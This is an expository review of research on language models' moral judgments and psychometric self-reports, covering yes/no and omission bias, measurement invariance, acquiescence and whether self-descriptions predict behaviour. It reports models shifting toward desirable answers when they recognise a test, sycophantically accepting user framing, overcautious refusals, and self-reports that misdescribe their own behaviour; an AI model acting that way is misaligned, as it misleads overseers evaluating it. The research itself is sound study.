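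Researchers tested people and language models for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. In some dilemmas, the altruistic option requires no action, such as staying in a job you hate because it helps a lot of people. In others, it requires you to do something. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

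They also found a bias towards answering "no". Changing the question from whether it would be wrong to do something to whether it would be wrong not to do it shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

In these averages, people who contradict themselves by saying "yes" twice cancel out people who say "no" twice. So Cheung and colleagues' results show that these models leaned towards "no" much more than people did, but they don't show that the models contradicted themselves more often overall.

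The biases seem to come from post-training. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both, but the base version didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for omission bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for you to give the word. In the second, the friend will do it unless you stop them. Someone who wants the deer put down should say "yes" to giving the word and "no" to stopping the friend. Someone who says "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

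The eight models said "no" to both in anywhere from 6% of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B), and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. But Gemini also said "yes" to both in 23% of pairs, so it favoured the same outcome in 71%, compared with 84% for Llama 3.1 70B.

In these pairs, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that simply tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas on which AI personas representing different moral philosophies disagreed. On average, models answered "no" to both questions in a pair about 30% of the time for these dilemmas, but only 12% of the time for a sample of the dilemmas left out. The study had no human participants.

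### Separating the answer from its form

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' verdicts. They argue that earlier conclusions about how models' moral judgments compare with people's don't hold up, because the way the options were presented had biased the models' answers.

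*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) followed up Cheung and colleagues' work with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A model's answer to a yes/no question might be biased toward the word "no", toward whichever option comes last, or toward agreeing with whatever the question proposes. To separate these biases, Huang posed 20 dilemmas in many forms, switching between "approve" and "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

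Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. It came almost entirely from the word "no" and the position of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed nearly unbiased at 0.08, but with neutral labels it tended strongly (0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing. An opposite effect of the word "no" had presumably hidden this tendency.

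The models' moral positions were steadier than their yes/no answers. When Huang had them rate each course of action on a numerical scale, the ratings largely agreed across 24 forms of the question. When the models wrote what they would do in their own words, they nearly always committed to one option, and these decisions typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. So when a model contradicts itself on a yes/no question, the cause may be how it turns a fairly stable position into a one-word answer.

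### Why close calls flip

Huang also found that the form of a question matters most when a model is nearly undecided. The formula is:

chance of choosing an option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(stance ± push) ÷ width))

Stance is how strongly the model favours the option, from −1 to 1. Push is the effect of the question's form, which is positive in one version and negative in the other. Width is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to choosing the option as its stance changes. With a push of 0.1 and a width of 0.2:

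| Stance | Chance in one version | Chance in the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 0.8 (strongly in favour) | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

The push is the same in both rows, but the gap is twelve times larger when the model is undecided. A study's flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many of its dilemmas leave the model undecided. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues found more double "no" answers in the dilemmas they selected, and why van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models flipped most on posts where their verdicts already varied between runs.

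If people work in a similar way, this is also a problem for comparing models with them. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people as a group were close to evenly split on the plain dilemmas, breaking the rule 57% of the time, while most of the models firmly kept to it. A model could therefore be as easily swayed as people and still move less. This can't fully explain the survey's results, because the models moved about as much as people when a dilemma stressed outcomes, but only half as much when it stressed closeness.

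To compare susceptibility fairly, researchers would need dilemmas on which the people and the model are about equally undecided. They could first ask both to rate each option, then match the dilemmas on those ratings.

### Steadier but easier to lead

A model that takes firmer positions can give more consistent answers without judging any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it judged best. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would help it judge well.

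The training rewarded good arguments rather than consistency, but the model became more consistent anyway. On difficult dilemmas, reversing the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its advice also became much more direct.

Other results stayed about the same or got worse. The model accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of everyday advice posts, up from 5.2%, and the rate also rose when a larger model scored the same answers. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When given each side's account of the same conflict, it sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).

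These results come from one small model, and the changes in framing and accuracy are modest. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a much larger trade-off when they gave the original model four carefully chosen example answers in its prompt, without further training. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, and it sided with the storyteller less often (26.8%). But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, and it said that 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas had no right answer, compared with 5 without the examples.

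## Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model

If a model's answers are as steady as a person's, its values may seem to be as steady too. That follows only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they check for it when they take a test from one country or language to another. They usually start from an equation for each question:

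answer = starting point + loading × trait + noise

A question's loading is how strongly the trait affects the answer. If a test is invariant, each question has the same starting point and loading in both groups, so respondents with the same level of the trait give the same answer on average.

Unequal loadings can distort a comparison of consistency. Suppose a question has a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.2 in a model. If a change of setting lowers the trait it measures by one point in both, people's answers fall by 0.8 points and the model's by 0.2. The model then looks four times steadier, although the trait changed equally in both.

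A questionnaire item can also assume something that is true of people but not of models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, point out that "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body. A model might disagree with that item because it is software, and its answer would then be little evidence of how sociable it is in conversation.

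Measurement invariance comes in degrees. Under configural invariance, the same questions belong to the same traits in people and models. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, meaning that each question is related to its trait equally strongly in both groups. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, so a person and a model with the same level of a trait would be expected to give the same answer on average. Lin wants researchers to establish scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales, before they compare models' scores with people's.

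### Who is the respondent?

Researchers usually test invariance with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. People who call themselves outgoing also tend to call themselves talkative, so those questions form a group, or factor. An exploratory analysis derives the groups from the answers, while a confirmatory one tests whether the answers fit groups chosen in advance.

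Either kind needs many respondents who differ from one another. One person's completed form contains a single answer to each question, so there is nothing to correlate. The same is true of a model, unless researchers find a way to treat it as many respondents:

| Respondent | What differs between respondents | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nothing, as there is only one | One person |
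| One run or conversation | Random draws and earlier text | One person on many occasions |
| A persona | The description in the prompt | A group of people, or one actor playing them |
| Each of a set of models | Training and size | A group of people |

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* treats each model as an individual and therefore leaves out factor analysis. Other studies treat a model as a population, which fits the view of Kovač and colleagues that a model contains many perspectives. But if researchers ask each question in a fresh prompt with no persona, the answers are sampled independently and correlate only by chance, unless something else varies between runs. Answers can also correlate if the model sees its earlier ones.

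Often there is hardly any variation in a model's answers to analyse. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most questions on every run, even at a temperature of 1.

### Looking for the human factors

To get varied answers, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a hundred short personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and does yoga. The models then answered the 60 questions of the BFI-2, a test of the Big Five personality traits. People's answers to this test form five fairly clean groups, one for each trait, but none of the models' answers grouped this way.

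The numerical evidence is less clear-cut. On a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers want at least 0.95, a simple statistical model with one factor per trait scored 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4. When the researchers split each trait into three narrower parts, as the test's designers intended, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Yet internal consistency was higher for GPT-4 (0.92) than for people (0.87). A researcher who looked only at internal consistency would have concluded that the test worked at least as well on GPT-4 as on people.

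Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, used repeated runs instead of personas. They compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, putting all the questions in one prompt. People's answers to a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire roughly followed the expected six traits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions, where agreeing lowers the score. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse.

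Correlations between traits could also have the opposite sign from those in people. Honesty-humility correlated at −0.57 with a scale of psychopathic tendencies in people, but at +0.41 in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These results are good evidence against treating runs of a model as a sample of people, but weaker evidence that the model has no traits. If one person answered afresh 400 times, the answers would vary with mood and indecision, and we would have no reason to expect that variation to show the six factors that distinguish people from one another. Peereboom and colleagues concede that "no instrument can be validated on a single individual", and that their method fails if a model is more like an individual than a population.

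### What persona prompts supply

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the questions and five ways of presenting the answers to simulate 1,250 respondents. Scores on two different Big Five tests had an average correlation of 0.90 for the best of the 18 models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and close to zero for the base models.

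The researchers tried factor analysis, though they doubted that it suited their data, because the same 50 biographies recurred throughout. Over 72% of the questions belonged to the expected factor with Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% with two weaker chat models.

Sühr and colleagues took their personas from an earlier version of this study, so the personas probably don't explain the disagreement. The models differed, and the main test had 300 questions instead of 60. Sühr and colleagues also required a close fit to the human pattern, and 72% might not have met that standard. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024), Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow failed to recover the Big Five from OpenAI's models with either of two styles of persona prompt.

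For values, a single phrase in the prompt can make a large difference. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values. They ran it 300 times with each type of prompt and compared the correlations between values in the models' answers with the correlations in answers from 53,472 people. Without a persona, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, while people rank it 16th, and it ranked caring for people close to it 18th, while people rank that first.

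The most successful prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". The models then scored neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle highly and opposite values low. Measured by the distance between the models' map of values and the human one, where 0 is a perfect match, the results at temperature 0.7 were:

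| Model | No persona | One value named | Only a title and surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The prompt itself made respondents differ in their values, which are what the questionnaire measures. But it specified only one of the 19 values, so the model had to infer the rest. Gemma 2 9B did about as well when given only a name.

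This shows that the models had learned which values tend to go together in people. A psychologist who knew Schwartz's theory could fill in the questionnaire for 19 imaginary people and produce much the same circle, but the result wouldn't measure the psychologist's own values. The poor result without a persona isn't a fair measure of the model's own values either, because there was little variation between runs to correlate.

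More detailed personas don't guarantee that a model's answers will follow the human pattern. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, had GPT-4 play 310 characters with detailed biographies and rate itself, in character, on 1,710 adjectives. Three of the six factors found in these ratings roughly matched HEXACO personality traits. All 310 characters gave the same answer for "murderous", "sadistic" and five other words, so the researchers had to drop those seven words.

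The most direct test of invariance uses newer models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people and asked them to answer as those people would. In the main study, Gemma 4 31B's answers always produced the expected five groups of questions, and other models' answers sometimes did. But no comparison with people reached metric invariance. More than half of the questions had significantly different loadings in models and people, and the loadings were often stronger in the models.

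Stronger loadings make models' answers correlate more closely with one another than people's do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise describe their simulated employees as too coherent. But coherent answers don't necessarily follow the human pattern. For 10 of the 37 models they tested, the factors behind answers to a work engagement questionnaire matched the human factors no better than chance.

Human groups often fail invariance tests too. In a second dataset that Zhang and Ma used, even people's answers didn't sort cleanly into the Big Five traits. Failing these tests therefore doesn't prove that models lack traits. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have it at all.

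### Agreeing with everything

A model can give steady answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait. Suppose a person and a model answer two items from the BFI-2 on its scale from 1 to 5, and the model tends to agree with whatever it reads. Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the bias like this:

trait = 3 + (answer to normal item − answer to reversed item) ÷ 2

bias = (answer to normal item + answer to reversed item) ÷ 2 − 3

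| | "Is outgoing, sociable" | "Tends to be quiet" (reversed) | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The model would score 4 on a test made up only of items like the first, and seem fairly extraverted. If all the items were like the second, it would score 6 − 4 = 2 and seem fairly introverted. It could get the same score every time it took either test, and paraphrasing the items wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would still tend to agree with a paraphrase of "outgoing".

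Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency on a scale where scores are twice the bias shown in the table, so the model in the table would score 2. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.6, while people averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people.

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 chat models, including GPT-5.4 and recent versions of Claude, on 300 personality items. People who agreed more with the normal items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed more with the normal items also agreed more with the reversed ones, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the lasting differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people.

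These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show that a typical model's answers are 81 to 90% bias. If chat models have similar traits because of similar training, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences between them. Most of the 56 models were small or medium-sized open models, and five gave the same answer to all 300 items. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about double it on openness and extraversion.

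Across 29 personality and risk tests, models' answers appeared reliable when nearly all the items pointed the same way, with internal consistency of 0.85 to 0.96. Internal consistency fell to about zero or below when half the items were reversed. If the models had similar traits, that would also contribute to the fall, but it can't explain why their answers were more consistent than people's on the one-sided tests.

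Some of the models leaned towards disagreeing, so a trained habit of pleasing the user can't fully explain the problem. The problem also isn't universal. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had models simulate answers to a survey about learning, and Claude and Gemini correctly treated reversed items as opposites.

Some tests have built-in checks for careless or indiscriminate answering. *MindShift* (2025) applied the checks from the MMPI, a long clinical personality test, to older Qwen and Llama models. Models that passed a check for contradictory answers had good internal consistency, and those that failed gave untrustworthy results. *MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is valid for models. The study's other main evidence is that when a prompt gave a model a certain trait, the model's scores nearly always moved in the right direction, but that mainly shows that the models understood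 the prompt and the questions.

### Desirable answers, familiar tests and trained self-descriptions

Reversed items don't catch answers chosen to look good. A model that always gives the most admirable answer will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, just as a kind respondent would, so Meyer and colleagues' method would count this pattern as a trait. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers shifted towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they saw more of a questionnaire. The shift was larger in more capable models, apparently because they recognised that they were taking a test.

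A model may also have seen the questionnaire in training. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked models to recite the questionnaire items used in their study, and the models did so word for word at most 4.7% of the time. Models that recalled more didn't resemble people more closely. But these were Lithuanian translations of workplace questionnaires, and models may know the English Big Five tests much better. A model could also recognise that an item is about extraversion without being able to recite it.

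Two other findings hint that a model's familiarity with a test matters. Meyer and colleagues found more bias on risk tests than on personality tests, and suggest that training data contain more about personality tests. Peereboom and colleagues also used a scale of dark traits published after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended. Neither model's answers to this scale had enough shared variation for a factor analysis, although both models' answers to the older HEXACO test did. The difference could also arise because items on the dark-trait scale, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", have an obviously desirable answer.

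Developers also train models in how to describe themselves. A model trained to deny having feelings will consistently disagree that it often feels sad, and a psychologist's scoring key will count this as emotional stability. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences in the models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about inner experience, and models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers.

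Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, since developers may want models to be agreeable without presenting themselves as human. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored very differently, so developers may not be aiming for a particular score. The interpretation is also incomplete, because ratings of the items' content, including inner experience and desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

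### Equal scores from different sources

Suppose people and a set of models both have a test-retest reliability of 0.80 on a personality test without reversed items. The lasting differences behind that 80% can be in the trait or in the bias. Taking figures from the middle of Meyer and colleagues' ranges, 12% for people and 85% for models:

people: 0.80 × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.70 from the trait

models: 0.80 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.12 from the trait

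The models' scores are as reliable as people's, but people's scores mostly reflect personality, while the models' mostly reflect a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. That reliability would still be useful to someone who only wants to predict answers to the same test, but it wouldn't show that the models' personalities are as stable as people's.

The ipsative correlations in earlier sections aren't affected by a uniform shift towards agreeing, so such a shift can't explain why GPT-3.5's priorities changed order after a joke. Desirable answering is harder to rule out, because it raises the scores of some values more than others and could keep a model's ranking of them steady from one conversation to the next.

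## Whether consistent answers predict what a model does

People's answers to questionnaires are a weak guide to what they will do on any one occasion. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises the human research. A broad trait such as conscientiousness rarely correlates above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, although Mischel put the limit at 0.30. Questions about a particular intention predict behaviour better. In a 2001 meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner, people's intentions correlated with their behaviour at about 0.47.

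If scores are normally distributed, someone with an above-average intention has a 66% chance of being above average on the behaviour when the correlation is 0.47, and a 56% chance when it is 0.20. The weak correlation (below 0.3) between the benevolence of Mixtral's characters and the coins they gave to beggars would therefore not be unusual in people.

Traits predict single acts poorly because so much else affects each act. An intention to go running tomorrow already takes account of the weather forecast and a sore knee, while a conscientiousness score doesn't. Traits should predict the average of many acts better:

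correlation with the average of k acts = r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c))

Here r is the trait's correlation with one act and c is the correlation between two acts. If both are 0.20, the trait's correlation with an average of 20 acts is 0.41. Researchers usually average many outputs from each model, so 0.20 is too low a human baseline for most of the studies below.

### Low sexism scores and stereotyped letters

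In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on the sexism, racism and morality scales with their behaviour in three tasks:

- **Sexism:** Each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of various ages and occupations. The researchers counted words that people tend to use more for one sex, such as "confident" for men and "warm" for women.
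- **Racism:** A user who gave their race as white or Black asked which neighbourhoods to live in. The researchers compared the incomes, rents and unemployment rates of the areas that the model recommended.
- **Morality:** The model gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which action the advice favoured.

The scales correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores predicted behaviour poorly. For sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled the letters it wrote for women with praise for their warmth.

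Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training but a request for a reference letter doesn't. Larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism scale but show more bias in their housing advice.

The test of sexism has a flaw, however. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Suppose two letters are identical except for the pronouns, with 400 words and ten other words from this category in each. If the woman's letter has 12 uses of "her", and the man's has ten of "his" and two of "him", then:

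woman's letter: 22 ÷ 378 ≈ 0.058

man's letter: 12 ÷ 388 ≈ 0.031

ratio: 0.058 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 1.9

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the letters look stereotyped only because of English grammar. The final score averages five categories of words, which reduces the error, but the error could still change how the models rank.

The housing test doesn't have this problem, but it may measure something other than the attitude on the scale. A model could disagree that Black Americans should try harder and still send Black users to poorer areas, because it matches users with neighbours of their own race. The questionnaire would not detect this, though it would be a serious fault in a housing adviser.

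The comparison also included only 16 models. With so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.5, positive or negative, could plausibly be due to chance, so the weak correlations don't rule out a link as strong as the one in people.

### Personality scores and a card game

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation, along with several tasks from psychology. In one task, the researchers told the model that a bad card would lose it points and end the game, then had it choose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, and the researchers checked whether it changed its answer when a user disagreed.

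For most pairs of trait and task, human research suggests the direction of the link between them. Agreeable people, for example, should give way to others more often. Only about 24% of the links in models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from human research, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But chance alone would make only 5 to 10% of the links significant, depending on the threshold, so the models' answers may have had some relation to their behaviour, though not the one found in people.

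These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because Han and colleagues mostly compared 27 runs of the same model, whereas human studies compare different people. They tested, for example, whether GPT-4o gave in more often in runs where it rated itself slightly more agreeable than usual.

The runs differed in their system prompt, temperature and random draws, and the analysis controlled for the first two. The remaining differences came mainly from the random draws, and a draw in the questionnaire conversation can't influence a separate conversation about cards. If a model's answers were perfectly steady, there would be no variation to relate to its behaviour. An analysis that pooled all 12 models could detect differences between them, but its significant links were also split about evenly between the direction seen in people and the opposite direction.

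The researchers' persona experiment is more convincing. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly more likely to give way to the user. Telling models to have strong self-control had no clear effect on how many cards they turned over.

But the card game may be a poor test of self-control, because the prompt tells the model to get as many points as possible. If 31 cards are worth 10 points each and one loses 205, turning over another card raises the expected score as long as the good cards left are worth more than 205 points in total. The best choice is therefore to turn over 11 cards, whatever the player's personality. Personality can affect how people play when they misjudge the odds or get carried away, but a model that does the arithmetic may not show that effect.

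The honesty tasks are also questionable as tests of honesty, because a person can be overconfident without being dishonest. The tasks measure whether a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy, and whether it reports the same confidence when asked again.

### Asking about the exact behaviour

In the 2026 study, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether poorly matched questions explained the earlier result. They asked 11 models about the specific behaviour in each task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. They also compared asking in the same conversation as the task with asking in a separate one:

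| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stating steady confidence ("honesty") | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to a user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Associating groups with good or bad words | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, within the range for people's intentions. Even then, Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 for these tasks. So the objection is partly right, and specific questions do predict behavior better.

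The same-conversation figure overstates how well the models' answers predict their behavior, because the questions can influence what the models do next. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to adopt it. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, the average for the three tasks was about 0.2, and only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive link overall.

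The models' answers most clearly failed to predict whether they would give way to a user. Their stated intentions were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two cases was almost uncorrelated (−0.02). We can't expect a questionnaire to predict behaviour that changes this much depending on whether the questionnaire came first.

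In the word-association task, models' associations were more stereotyped when their answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers had predicted this because trying to suppress a bias can have a similar effect in people. Including this task lowers the same-conversation average from 0.40 to 0.25, the bottom of the human range.

### A questionnaire written for models

Human personality questionnaires may also cover the wrong traits for models. Models might be able to describe many of their own tendencies accurately, but a question about parties wouldn't test that. Juan Manuel Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and used them in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

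Each model answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations. The answers formed five groups, and the models' scores on them were stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. Contreras then collected 100 responses from each model to ordinary user requests, 2,500 in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses, and three AI judges rated all of them.

| Tendency | Models' self-descriptions and people's ratings | AI judges' and people's ratings |
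|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). That is well below the 0.41 one might expect for people when researchers average 20 acts, but closer to the figure for single acts.

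Unreliable ratings don't explain the gap. A correlation can be corrected for them by dividing it by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which was 0.62 for guardedness:

−0.14 ÷ √0.62 ≈ −0.18

People could tell fairly reliably which models were more guarded, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

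Verbosity is the only possible exception, and the evidence for it is weak. With 25 models, the confidence interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The correlation between how verbose models said they were and how many words they wrote was only 0.12.

The models' self-descriptions weren't even consistent across types of question. The models rated how much they agreed with statements about themselves, and also said what they would do in described situations. Both types of question covered the same tendencies but produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. Repeating the same questionnaire would not have revealed this inconsistency.

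On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. Using only AI judges would therefore have made the self-descriptions look much more accurate.

### What models know about themselves

A model's self-description could also match its behaviour only because it is true of chat models in general. If all chat models apologise a lot, the answer "I apologise a lot" is correct for any of them, even if it isn't based on information about that particular model.

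In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behaviour in different situations, using nine tests of behaviour. In one test, models predicted for each of many exam subjects how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

| What the researchers used as the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
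|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and less well than other models' answers about themselves. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The predictions were consistent when repeated, so random variation can't explain their poor accuracy.

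Blandfort and Pawar's study shows that these models have little special knowledge of their own behaviour. It doesn't show that people would do much better, because people weren't asked to make similar predictions. Someone might know that they are more irritable than their friends but be no better than a friend at predicting which meetings will irritate them.

### Stated values and choices

Most of these studies concern traits or attitudes, but Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared values directly in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked 16 values from the answers. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

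When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value from each pair, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer that it had no preference or that it depended, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Forcing a model to choose between values it barely distinguishes probably adds noise to the ranking. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below, because they made too few choices to give a useful ranking.

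A correlation of 0.7 between a trait and a single act would be impressive, but this one is ipsative, so it can be high just because most respondents have similar priorities. That may be true of models, since *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that 20 leading models had similar preferences when choosing between tasks they then had to perform. Researchers should therefore check whether a model's stated ranking predicts its own choices better than it predicts another model's. Choosing an action in a written dilemma is also more like answering a questionnaire than writing a reference letter is.

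### Why beliefs predict decisions better

Smolin and Wilder (2026) predicted models' decisions much more successfully in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result.

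For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test a patient. Some of the decision prompts gave the model a rule, for example to act if the probability was above 20%. Others described how bad different mistakes would be or offered a bet.

The researchers tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decisions with a stated or implied threshold, one version of their formula is:

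log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The researchers estimated a and b from the model's other decisions. If a is 0, b is 3 and the threshold is 20%, a model will act 83% of the time when its belief is 30% and 8% of the time when its belief is 10%.

For the most capable models, the inferred beliefs explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in answers the researchers had held back (correlations of about 0.77 to 0.95). Just asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, were much less predictable, and their answers depended more on whether a decision was presented as a bet.

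Several differences from the trait studies probably explain why beliefs predict decisions so well. The question and the decision concern the same patient, so they match even more closely than an intention and an act. The patients also differ a lot, so there is plenty of variation to predict, while chat models may all be rather similar in how helpful or cautious they are.

A model can estimate a patient's risk without knowing anything about itself. Its training rewards it for getting many facts right, and it can use the same knowledge for both its estimate and its decision. But training on self-descriptions may mostly reward what sounds good, without checking whether the model behaves as it says.

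The decisions were also answers to short prompts, so the study doesn't show that beliefs would predict a model's behaviour over a long task. The beliefs weren't fixed. When two of the models reasoned before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their estimates for the same case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to write.

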